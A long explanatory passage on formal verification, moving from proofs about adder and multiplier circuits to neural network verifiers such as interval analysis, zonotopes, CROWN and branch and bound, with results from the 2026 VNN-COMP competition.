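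The induction does not apply directly to faster adders, which calculate the carries separately so that high positions don't have to wait for low ones. But a SAT solver can show that a faster adder always gives the same output as the ripple-carry one. In *SAT, Computer Algebra, Multipliers*, Kaufmann, Biere and Kauers (2020) call this kind of comparison "rather trivial" for such solvers.

Decision diagrams also suit addition. If the diagram tests the two numbers' bits in pairs, starting from the lowest position, the earlier bits affect the rest of the sum only through the carry. The diagram for the highest bit of a 64-bit sum therefore needs only about 200 nodes.

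### Multiplying the same numbers

A 64-bit multiplier has the same 2^128 input pairs but is much harder to verify. In long multiplication, each bit of one number is multiplied by each bit of the other. The middle column adds up 64 of these products plus the carries from every column to its right, so a single carry bit is not enough to summarise the columns already added.

*On the complexity of VLSI implementations and graph representations of Boolean functions* (Bryant, 1991) proved that decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially with the number of bits, whatever order they test the bits in. After testing some of the input bits, a diagram needs a separate node for every situation that could still make a difference to the answer. Bryant showed that for any order there is a fixed multiplier, with only two bits set to 1, for which the number of such situations is exponential. Multiplying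 a number by this multiplier means adding two shifted copies of the number. An order that brings the right bits together for one shift separates them for another, so no order is good for every multiplier.

Bryant's lower bound was 2^(n/8) nodes for n-bit numbers. As Bollig points out in *Integer Multiplication and the Complexity of Binary Decision Diagrams*, this still allowed a 64-bit multiplier to have a diagram of just 256 nodes. Philipp Woelfel later proved a much stronger bound, which requires more than 70 million nodes for 64 bits and more than 3 × 10^17 for 128 bits. These bounds apply to one way of representing multiplication. They don't show that every proof about a multiplier must be long, and multiplier circuits are fairly small.

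SAT solvers struggled too, and *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2017) calls circuits containing multipliers one of their "key persisting weaknesses". The most successful automatic methods use algebra instead, treating each gate as an equation between ordinary numbers. When v and w are each 0 or 1, "v and w" equals vw, and "exactly one of v and w" equals v + w − 2vw. For example, a circuit that adds two bits a and b has the outputs carry = ab and sum = a + b − 2ab. Substituting these into 2·carry + sum gives 2ab + a + b − 2ab. The ab terms cancel, leaving a + b, so the circuit is correct for all four inputs.

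For a multiplier, the software starts with the output number minus the product of the two input numbers. It works backwards through the circuit, replacing each gate's output with the expression for that gate and simplifying as it goes (x² can become x, for instance, because x is 0 or 1). The circuit is correct exactly when the result is zero. By 2017, applying this method one column at a time had allowed ordinary algebra software to verify simple multipliers of up to 64 bits.

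Here the intermediate expressions may grow exponentially. An "or" of four variables expands into 15 terms, and an "or" of 64 variables into about 1.8 × 10^19. The fast adders that many multipliers use for their last stage contain long runs of "or" gates. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore replace the last stage with a ripple-carry adder, use a SAT solver to prove that the replacement does not change the output, and verify the rest by algebra. Their tool handled multipliers with 2,048-bit inputs, which have about 10^1,233 input pairs. It also produces a certificate for the algebraic part, which a separate program can check.

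Timings reported by Li, Li and Xu (2026) in *Arisca* show that a circuit with fewer possible inputs can take longer to verify. Their algebraic tool verified a 256-bit adder in 15 milliseconds and a multiplier for 127-bit and 129-bit numbers in 35 seconds. The multiplier took about 2,300 times as long, although the adder has about 10^77 times as many possible inputs.

Two circuits can compute the same function, yet one can be much harder to verify than the other. Arisca verified all 310 of the 64-bit multipliers in a standard collection. Li and colleagues also tested versions that optimisation programs had rewired without changing what they compute. With a limit of 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each circuit, Arisca verified 277 after one kind of optimisation and 222 after another. For AMulet 2.2, a later version of the tool by Kaufmann and colleagues, the number fell from 243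 to 23 and 7. The rewiring had hidden the small adders that the tools look for inside a multiplier.

This result is less encouraging for neural networks than the success with adders. Engineers build circuits from standard parts, and verification tools exploit those parts when they can find them, but ordinary training does not push a network towards any such form.

### Industrial use and its price

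In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor was found to give wrong answers to some divisions, which gave chip makers a strong reason to pay for proofs. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how Intel later used formal verification as the main check on the Core i7's execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out all the processor's elementary instructions. For that part, Intel's engineers dropped the usual testing, which involves running simulations until they have exercised enough of the design.

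They relied on symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of particular 0s and 1s. One run gives formulas for the outputs that hold for every value of those variables, much as the algebra above gave a + b for all four inputs. The verification took about twenty person-years. Intel later verified this part of its processors routinely, covering more than 3,000 elementary instructions.

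Verification tools still need considerable human work. Kaufmann and colleagues note that theorem provers combined with SAT solvers can certify industrial multipliers, but not automatically. The tools also have faults. Li and colleagues found that RevSCA-2.0, a competing program, rejected some correct multipliers.

Model checkers still fail on many large designs because of state explosion, particularly on systems with many processes running at once and software with complicated data. Clarke calls state explosion "inevitable in worst case" and says the progress has been made on classes of systems that often occur in practice. For larger systems, engineers usually write the proof in pieces, as the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel did.

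Neural networks are hard to verify for a different reason than concurrent software. A ripple-carry adder passes one bit from each position to the next, but each layer of an ACAS Xu network passes 50 numbers to the next layer, where every neuron uses all of them. An exact description of the values a layer can output may become unmanageable after a few layers, so many network verifiers use abstraction, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it.

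## Passing whole sets of inputs through a network

Abstraction lets a verifier check infinitely many inputs in one calculation. The verifier starts with a set that contains every input the specification covers. For each layer in turn, it then computes a set that contains every value the layer can produce from those inputs. If every point in the final set meets the postcondition, the specification holds.

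An abstract step is sound if the set it returns contains the true output for every point in the set it receives. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) point out in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that a chain of sound steps is itself sound. Proving the whole method sound therefore takes only a short proof about each kind of operation.

The final set may also contain points that the network never produces, so the method is incomplete and may fail to prove a true specification.

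Verifiers use several shapes of set, which differ in how closely they fit and how much computation they need. A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, is enough to compare them:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- y = h1 − h2

The true minimum of y is 0. Since x2 is never negative, x1 − x2 never exceeds x1 + x2, so h2 never exceeds h1 and y is never negative. It equals 0 when both inputs are 0.

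### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number a lower and an upper bound. Here x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2, and x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. After the ReLU, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1. The lowest value of h1 minus the highest value of h2 is −1, so a few additions and comparisons prove that y ≥ −1 for infinitely many inputs.

The bound is loose because y can never equal −1. That would require h1 to be 0 and h2 to be 1 for the same input, but h1 is 0 only when x1 and x2 are both 0, and h2 is 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The two intervals don't record which values of h1 and h2 occur together.

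### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps some of that information. It represents every number as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. The inputs become x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2. Adding and subtracting such expressions is exact, and a variable that appears in two neurons can partly cancel when the network subtracts one neuron's value from the other's.

ReLU causes difficulty only at unstable neurons, which are on for some of the inputs under study and off for others. In this network, h1 is stable because x1 + x2 is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged. But h2 is unstable because x1 − x2 can have either sign.

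Let z be the value that enters an unstable neuron, with lower bound l below 0 and upper bound u above 0. The standard rule, which Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, set out, replaces max(0, z) with λz + μ + μe. Here λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)), and e is a new variable between −1 and 1 that covers the error. For h2, l is −1 and u is 1, so λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.25. This gives:

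- h1 = 1 + 0.5e1 + 0.5e2
- h2 = 0.25 + 0.25e1 − 0.25e2 + 0.25e3
- y = 0.75 + 0.25e1 + 0.75e2 − 0.25e3

The three variables can lower y by at most 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.25, so y ≥ −0.5. They can raise it by the same amount, so y ≤ 2, which is the true maximum.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation places each neuron's output between two straight lines. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced the best-known version, CROWN. For an unstable ReLU neuron h = max(0, z), with l and u as before, the bounds are

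az ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above this line. The lower line is valid because az is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

For h2, the upper line gives h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Since h1 is exactly x1 + x2, it follows that

y ≥ x1 + x2 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5.

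Neither input is negative, so y ≥ −0.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron there with one of its lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and continues until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound on the output, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its lower line and one with a negative coefficient gets its upper line. The verifier looks for the worst case only at the end, after each input's contributions have been added together or cancelled.

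The choice of a affects how tight the bounds are, but any value from 0 to 1 keeps them sound. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u is at least as large as −l and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU graph. This let them certify input changes up to 26 percent larger than an earlier method could. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) describes a later refinement that adjusts a for each neuron by gradient ascent to tighten the final bound.

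The method also works for other operations that fit between two linear functions, including sine, multiplication and the smooth activation functions that some networks use instead of ReLU. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) treats a neural controller, a model of the machine it controls and a stability certificate as a single function, and bounds it over a whole region of states. Its verifier, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 competition.

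### What one pass costs

According to Zhang and colleagues, CROWN takes on the order of m²n³ operations for a network with m layers of n neurons. Rewriting the bounds of n neurons in terms of the previous layer means multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications. Getting from layer k back to the inputs takes up to k of these products. The verifier has to do this for every layer, because the lines for an unstable neuron depend on that neuron's own l and u, so the total is about 1 + 2 + … + m products, or roughly m²/2.

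The number of possible inputs does not appear in this formula. For an ACAS Xu network, with seven layers of weights and at most 50 neurons in each, m²n³ is about 6 million. If its five inputs were 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, the number of possible inputs would rise from about 10^48 to about 10^96, but CROWN would need no more operations. Doubling the network's width, however, would multiply the number of operations by about eight, and doubling its depth would multiply it by about four.

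Interval propagation requires less computation. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) puts the amount at about that of running the network twice.

Zhang and colleagues could certify a network of over 10,000 neurons against small changes to an image in about a minute on one processor core, while Reluplex, which gives exact answers, could take several hours on a network with 300 neurons. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combined CROWN with cryptography that keeps a network's weights secret, and produced robustness proofs for networks with up to 2.9 million parameters in five minutes. These networks are still tiny next to a large language model, and each proof covers only inputs very close to a single given input.

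### How the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds can become useless even when every neuron is stable. Suppose each layer turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), with biases large enough to keep every neuron on. Apart from constants, two such layers give (2a, 2b), so the true range of each number doubles. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at each layer, so the width quadruples over two layers. After 20 layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Zonotopes and linear relaxation are exact here because every neuron is stable.

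Those two methods also lose precision when neurons are unstable. The gap between the upper line and the ReLU graph is widest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This gap is 0.5 if z ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 if z ranges from −2 to 2. Loose bounds in one layer therefore widen the gaps in the next, which loosens the bounds further. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, because the estimated range of z includes 0 when the true range doesn't.

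Quantised networks, which store numbers in a few bits to save memory and computation, have an additional source of error. Debbas and colleagues bound the difference between a network's outputs and those of its quantised copy. In the simplest case, their method treats rounding to a whole number as adding an error of at most 0.5. Each neuron in the quantised copy also clamps its value to the range that the available bits can represent. The method handles rounding and clamping in one step, so each neuron adds one error variable instead of two.

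In their tests on ten ACAS Xu networks, the bounds loosened quickly as the starting set grew. The inputs ranged over a box around a fixed point. When the box's radius increased less than ninefold, from 3/256 to 26/256, the average zonotope bound widened about 480-fold, from 2.3 to 1,108. Most of this width probably comes from the method, not the networks. Finer rounding should bring the two networks' outputs closer together, but at a radius of 19/256, going from 6-bit to 10-bit numbers changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3 percent.

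Tighter shapes take longer to compute. The plain zonotope analysis took about 2 milliseconds on average. Adding constraints that exclude some impossible neuron outputs narrowed the bounds by 36 percent on average but took about 190 times as long.

### What convex shapes cannot do

Better lines cannot remove all the looseness. When z ranges from −1 to 1, the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ (z + 1)/2 describe a triangle. This is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU graph (a set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points). The bound of −0.5 in the worked network comes from the point z = 0, h = 0.5, which the neuron never produces. This point lies halfway between (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which are both on the ReLU graph, so every convex set that contains the graph must include it.

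Researchers call this limit the single-neuron convex barrier. It applies to CROWN, which *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes as a fast, greedy way to solve a relaxation that treats each neuron separately. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites a proof that even the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers.

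Treating several neurons together can tighten the bounds. In the worked network, the smallest convex set containing all the pairs (h1, h2) that actually occur gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. The bound is exact because y is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, and a weighted sum has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex set containing it.

This no longer holds if more ReLU layers follow. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the first layer of a network with two inputs produces pairs (u1, u2), and the later layers compute |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both occur, so any convex set around the possible pairs also contains their midpoint (1, 1). The output there would be 0, but (1, 1) never occurs and the true minimum is 1. Mao and colleagues proved that the error can be arbitrarily large, depending on the network, even if the relaxation treats all the neurons in each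 layer together. Treating a fixed number of layers together doesn't remove the problem either. Exact bounds become possible if the verifier adds carefully chosen neurons that leave the network's function unchanged, or divides the inputs into suitable pieces.

Intervals have stricter limits, as the two-neuron network for the absolute value of x shows. For x between −1 and 1, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation gives exactly 1, because the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. Redesigning the network does not always remove this error. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) cites a proof that ReLU networks cannot encode the class of convex functions made of straight pieces, which includes the absolute value, in a way that makes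 interval analysis exact.

Mirman and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network that classifies a certain set of three points on a line, there is a valid robustness specification that intervals cannot prove. This specification requires robustness almost up to the boundary between neighbouring labels. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved a limit that holds even when there are gaps between the regions where labels must hold. Suppose points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and each label must hold within a distance r of its point, where r is at most 1. Once there are 2/r + 5 points (rounded up), which is nine points when r is 0.5, intervals cannot prove this for any network with one hidden layer, even though some of these networks are robust at all the points.

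These limits arise even in networks with few inputs. The networks of Mirman and colleagues have one input, and the example from Mao and colleagues has two.

### Training networks that are easy to bound

Certified training makes a network easier to verify. It places a small box around each training example and passes the box through the network. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on how far the correct label's score exceeds each of the others anywhere in the box. Training then adjusts the weights to raise this bound as well as to reduce the network's error on the example itself.

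Tighter bounds don't always improve training. According to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, training with linear relaxation takes a lot of computation and, for large boxes, constrains the network so much that it becomes less accurate. The paper's method, CROWN-IBP, bounds the intermediate layers with intervals, which take little computation, and computes the final bound with one backward CROWN pass.

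Networks trained this way make more mistakes. Standard accuracy is the share of test images a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those correctly labelled images for which there is also a proof that no small change alters the label. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at roughly 60 percent, when the best standard accuracy was above 95 percent. They think the limits of interval analysis partly explain this gap.

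Newer methods still trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares its method, AD-CERT, with the earlier CC-DIST. On average, CC-DIST's standard accuracy was 1.69 percentage points higher, but its certified accuracy was 3.52 points lower. Developers who want proofs may therefore have to accept a network that is somewhat worse at its ordinary task.

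### Proofs about a whole input space

A robustness proof for one photograph covers only images very similar to it. A global specification that required every two nearby inputs to receive the same label would rule out every useful classifier, because two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary between labels can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers only labels that the network gives with high confidence. In its stricter version, no input near a confidently labelled one may receive a different label. In the weaker version, a different label counts as a violation only if the network is confident about that label too.

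Both versions compare two runs of the same network, and bounding the runs separately gives loose bounds on the difference between their outputs. In the worked example, two runs with the same input have equal outputs. But each run has its own error variable for h2, which contributes up to 0.25 in either direction, so subtracting one zonotope from the other allows a difference of up to 0.5. TwoSafe, Athavale and colleagues' tool, also tracks the difference between the runs through every layer, which gives a difference of exactly 0 in this example.

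One network used to test TwoSafe recognises physical activities from 561 sensor readings and has 500 ReLU neurons. Each reading could take any value from −1 to 1, which covers the whole normalised input space. TwoSafe proved in 1.4 seconds that changing each reading by up to 0.001 never alters a label the network gives with more than 70 percent confidence. TwoSafe took 6,742 seconds to prove the same property for an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs, over just part of its input space. With the confidence threshold at 60 percent, the ACAS Xu proof did not finish within the two-hour limit.

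The number of inputs does not explain this difference. The ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers, which gives errors more chance to build up. The activity network was also trained with a penalty on the size of its weights, which earlier studies had found helpful for verification. The experiments do not show how much each factor contributed.

The activity network is not robust to every small change. When each reading could change by up to 0.01, TwoSafe took 11 seconds to find a counterexample to the weaker version at 60 percent confidence.

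A single pass is often not enough for proofs of this kind. When the final zonotopes are too loose to settle the question, TwoSafe splits the starting set in two and analyses each part separately.

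## Splitting into cases without listing them all

When one pass through a network gives bounds too loose to decide whether it meets a specification, most verifiers use branch and bound. They divide the inputs into cases, bound each case separately, and divide again only where the bounds are still too loose.

In the previous section's small network, y = h1 − h2, linear relaxation proved only that y ≥ −0.5, although the true minimum is 0. All of the error came from h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), the network's only unstable neuron. Splitting on that neuron gives two cases:

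- If h2 is on, then h2 = x1 − x2, so y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2.
- If h2 is off, then h2 = 0, so y = x1 + x2.

Neither input is ever negative, so y ≥ 0 in both cases. Every input belongs to one of them, which completes the proof.

### The procedure

For a larger network, the verifier repeats the same move:

1. Bound the output over the whole input set. If the bound proves the specification, stop.
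2. Search for a counterexample, usually by moving from sample inputs in whichever direction brings the output closer to a violation. If the search finds one, stop.
3. Pick a case that is still open. Split it on an unstable neuron (on or off), or cut the range of one input in half.
4. Bound the two new cases and discard any that the bound proves. If open cases remain, go back to step 2.

The specification holds once no open cases are left. The method is sound because the cases together cover every input and each bound is sound. Fixing a neuron as on or off replaces the two lines that approximate it with an exact formula. This also narrows the ranges in later layers, which can make other neurons stable.

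For ReLU networks, splitting on neurons also makes the method complete. Once every neuron in a case is stable or fixed, the output is a linear function of the inputs, and standard methods find its exact minimum. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases. A proof that had to split on 40 neurons in every combination would have more than 10^12 cases.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the neuron. In the small network, the inputs form a square with sides of length 1. Cutting it into four equal squares and computing a lower bound on y for each proves y ≥ 0 on three of them. The fourth, at the corner where both inputs are near 0, gets a bound of −0.25. Each further round of quartering that corner halves the error. After six rounds in total, 19 squares of various sizes are enough to prove that y ≥ −0.01 everywhere, whereas a uniform grid as fine as the smallest square would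 have 4,096. No number of rounds proves y ≥ 0, because the corner square always gets a slightly negative bound, but splitting on the neuron proves it in two cases.

Splitting input ranges is most practical when a network has few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph gives about 10^925. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

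A verifier can also shrink a case without splitting it. For the small network, linear relaxation gave y ≥ 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5. The specification y ≥ 0 holds wherever the right-hand side is at least 0, so a violation could occur only where x1 + 3x2 < 1. In that region x2 is below 1/3, so the verifier can discard the other two-thirds of the square. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea for large networks and in some instances reduced the number of cases by 96 percent.

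### Why 2^N overstates the number of cases

An ACAS Xu network with N = 300 neurons has 2^300 conceivable activation patterns, but a verifier rarely has to fix every neuron. If fixing ten of them makes the bound tight enough, that single case settles up to 2^290 patterns.

Most of the patterns never occur anyway. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of inputs. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight conceivable patterns is missing. Ten lines make at most 56 regions, compared with 1,024 patterns. With d inputs, the lines become flat surfaces of dimension d − 1, and the largest possible number of regions is

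C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of N. When N is much larger than d, the last term dominates, which is where the earlier approximation N^d/d! comes from.

Deeper networks can have many more regions because the surface where a later neuron switches can bend wherever it meets an earlier neuron's surface. Consider a layer with one input x between 0 and 1 that computes 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 0.5). Its output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so the layer maps each half of the interval onto the whole interval. Each extra layer of this kind doubles the number of activation patterns, so ten in a row produce 1,024 patterns with only 20 neurons.

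Hanin and Rolnick showed that such folding is not typical. They considered networks with random weights and biases and proved that, in any sufficiently large cube of inputs, the expected number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d/d!, if N is at least d.

The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' values change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula. With one input, this is because a neuron switches each time its value crosses a threshold set by its bias, so it can switch many times only if its value swings back and forth across that threshold. In the folding network, every layer's output swings across its full range and the next threshold lies exactly in the middle. Random weights seldom produce this arrangement, and Hanin and Rolnick think ordinary training has difficulty finding it.

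Their rougher argument for the whole input space suggests an average of at most N^d/d! regions, which amounts to setting T to 1. The estimate of 2 × 10^10 regions for ACAS Xu comes from this bound. With five inputs, setting T to 2 would multiply the estimate by 32, to about 6 × 10^11, still far below 2^300.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on handwritten digits and counted regions along lines and on flat two-dimensional slices of the input space, because a full count was impractical. On the slices, the number began near N²/2 and changed little during training. They also tried to increase the number of regions by training a 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The network started with about 4,608 regions, as the formula predicts, and never exceeded a small multiple of that. No theorem guarantees that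 T stays small during training, and the proof does not cover convolutional networks, the usual type for images, because their neurons share weights.

The bound stops being useful when there are many inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the theorem gives only 2^N. For a network with 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a small photograph, N^d/d! is about 10^2,907 and 2^N is about 10^3,010, both far too many cases to list. Image robustness specifications make the problem easier because each covers only a small box around one photograph. Most neurons may be stable inside that box, and the verifier never has to split on stable neurons.

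### Boundaries are not failures

The largest possible number of regions is useful in, for example, theorems about how much data a network needs in order to learn, but treating it as typical is misleading. Yao (2025) does this in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, published a month after *The Alignment Trap*. Universal approximators are families of networks that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Yao takes the number of regions to be exponential in the number of neurons and treats the boundaries between regions as the places where "catastrophes" occur. The paper concludes that almost every input to a sufficiently complex network is a potential failure point, and that verification quickly becomes intractable.

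For a fixed number of inputs d, the typical number of regions grows much more slowly than 2^N as the number of neurons N increases. With five inputs, doubling N multiplies N^d/d! by 32 but squares 2^N.

A more serious problem is that crossing a boundary need not cause a failure. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, so the formulas on either side of a boundary agree there and only the slope changes. The absolute-value network has a boundary at x = 0, but moving x by 0.01 never changes its output by more than 0.01. In the network y = h1 − h2, the boundary is the line x1 = x2, and the specification y ≥ 0 holds on both sides. The slopes determine how far the output can move, and a count of regions doesn't include them.

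Yao also calculates the largest network that could be safe. For two inputs and changes of up to 0.001, the limit is a complexity of 2.8 × 10^−5, where complexity means something like the number of neurons. By this standard, even a single neuron whose weights are all 0 is unsafe, although its output never changes. The formula also lowers this limit as the input changes get smaller, which is backwards because smaller changes cross fewer boundaries.

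Yao is right that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can drastically alter the output of many networks. A verifier can often determine whether this can happen near a particular input. In one benchmark of 200 photographs at the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool found such a change for 33, proved that none existed for 127, and left the other 40 undecided.

### The 2026 competition

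That competition, VNN-COMP 2026, is the best available record of how well branch and bound works in practice. Its main part, the regular track, had 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The previous year's regular track had 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

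The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 instances (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 94 percent figure does not measure how easy neural networks are to verify in general. The participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the winner's developers proposed seven of them. Some proposers also removed instances that a single CROWN pass could prove, which made the remaining set harder.

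ACAS Xu had 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some attempts never finished. In 2026 each instance had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to complete a proof, which is far too short to examine 2 × 10^10 regions one by one. Faster hardware probably explains part of the improvement since 2017.

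SuperSimple, an entrant that never splits, shows roughly how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, applies CROWN and its refined version to the whole input set, and returns "unknown" if that fails. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 of the 139 specifications that hold. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 of 121, so splitting was almost unnecessary there.

These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

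| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16, an image classifier, is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications. Each specification concerns a single photograph and allows changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. So robustness near particular images can be proved for a network with 138 million parameters.

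The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsettled. Transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLU, which makes them harder to bound. The proposers had already made these two networks easier to verify by reducing them to two or three layers with three attention heads each (the parts that combine information from different areas of the image). The networks label only about 60 percent of test photographs correctly and are far smaller than a large language model.

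### Where the time runs out

Even the best tools sometimes run out of time on networks produced by certified training, which is meant to make verification easier. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed a benchmark on the subject, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks timed out. Kaulen regards this as a major obstacle to progress, since better training has little practical value if nobody can verify the resulting guarantees in reasonable time.

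Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 photographs in which each colour value may change by up to 2/255, or two steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. They differ in width:

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wide network appears less robust, but this may be because of the timeouts. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's robust accuracy would be 74.61 percent and the other network's 72.62 percent. The results therefore don't show which network is more robust.

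Two other networks had the same designs, but their specifications allowed changes of up to 8/255. Each value can then take up to 17 levels instead of 5, so a specification can cover about 10^1,633 times as many 8-bit images. Yet only about 1.3 percent of these tasks timed out, probably because training for larger changes produces networks that are easier to bound. However, these two networks label only 57 to 58 percent of the images correctly.

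For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these tasks, deliberately including many slow ones and 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38.

Another benchmark made networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. Its tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that some of its stable neurons become unstable. One way to do this uses the identity

z = c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z).

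A neuron that is always on passes on z unchanged. Two neurons can do the same job by computing the right-hand side, and both are unstable if c lies inside the range of z. Replacing the one neuron with these two gives a new network with the same output for every input, so any difference in how hard the two networks are to verify comes from how they compute that output. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances of this benchmark, which included some of the original networks, while PyRAT settled 94.

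### Errors, rounding and checkable proofs

Verifiers can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the regular track that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94 and nnenum 58. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The winner made one error, on an instance that no tool settled, so it had apparently reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

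A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because the organisers can refute a claimed proof only if some tool finds a violation. SobolBox, which relies on sampling, received credit for 115 verdicts that ACAS Xu specifications hold, although it proved none of them.

The vision transformers raise a similar doubt. A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 specifications, while no other tool proved more than 123. The proposers had removed every instance for which an intensive search found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the track. The competition's results cannot show whether its 200 verdicts are a real advance or include false proofs.

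Rounding can also make a correct method give a wrong answer. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore compute different outputs for the same network and input, and a verifier's lower bound can be slightly too high.

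Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. One tool could prove a specification while another "violated" it with an input just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must meet the specification exactly, and one fixed program computes the output. If that output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the fixed program also rounds its numbers.

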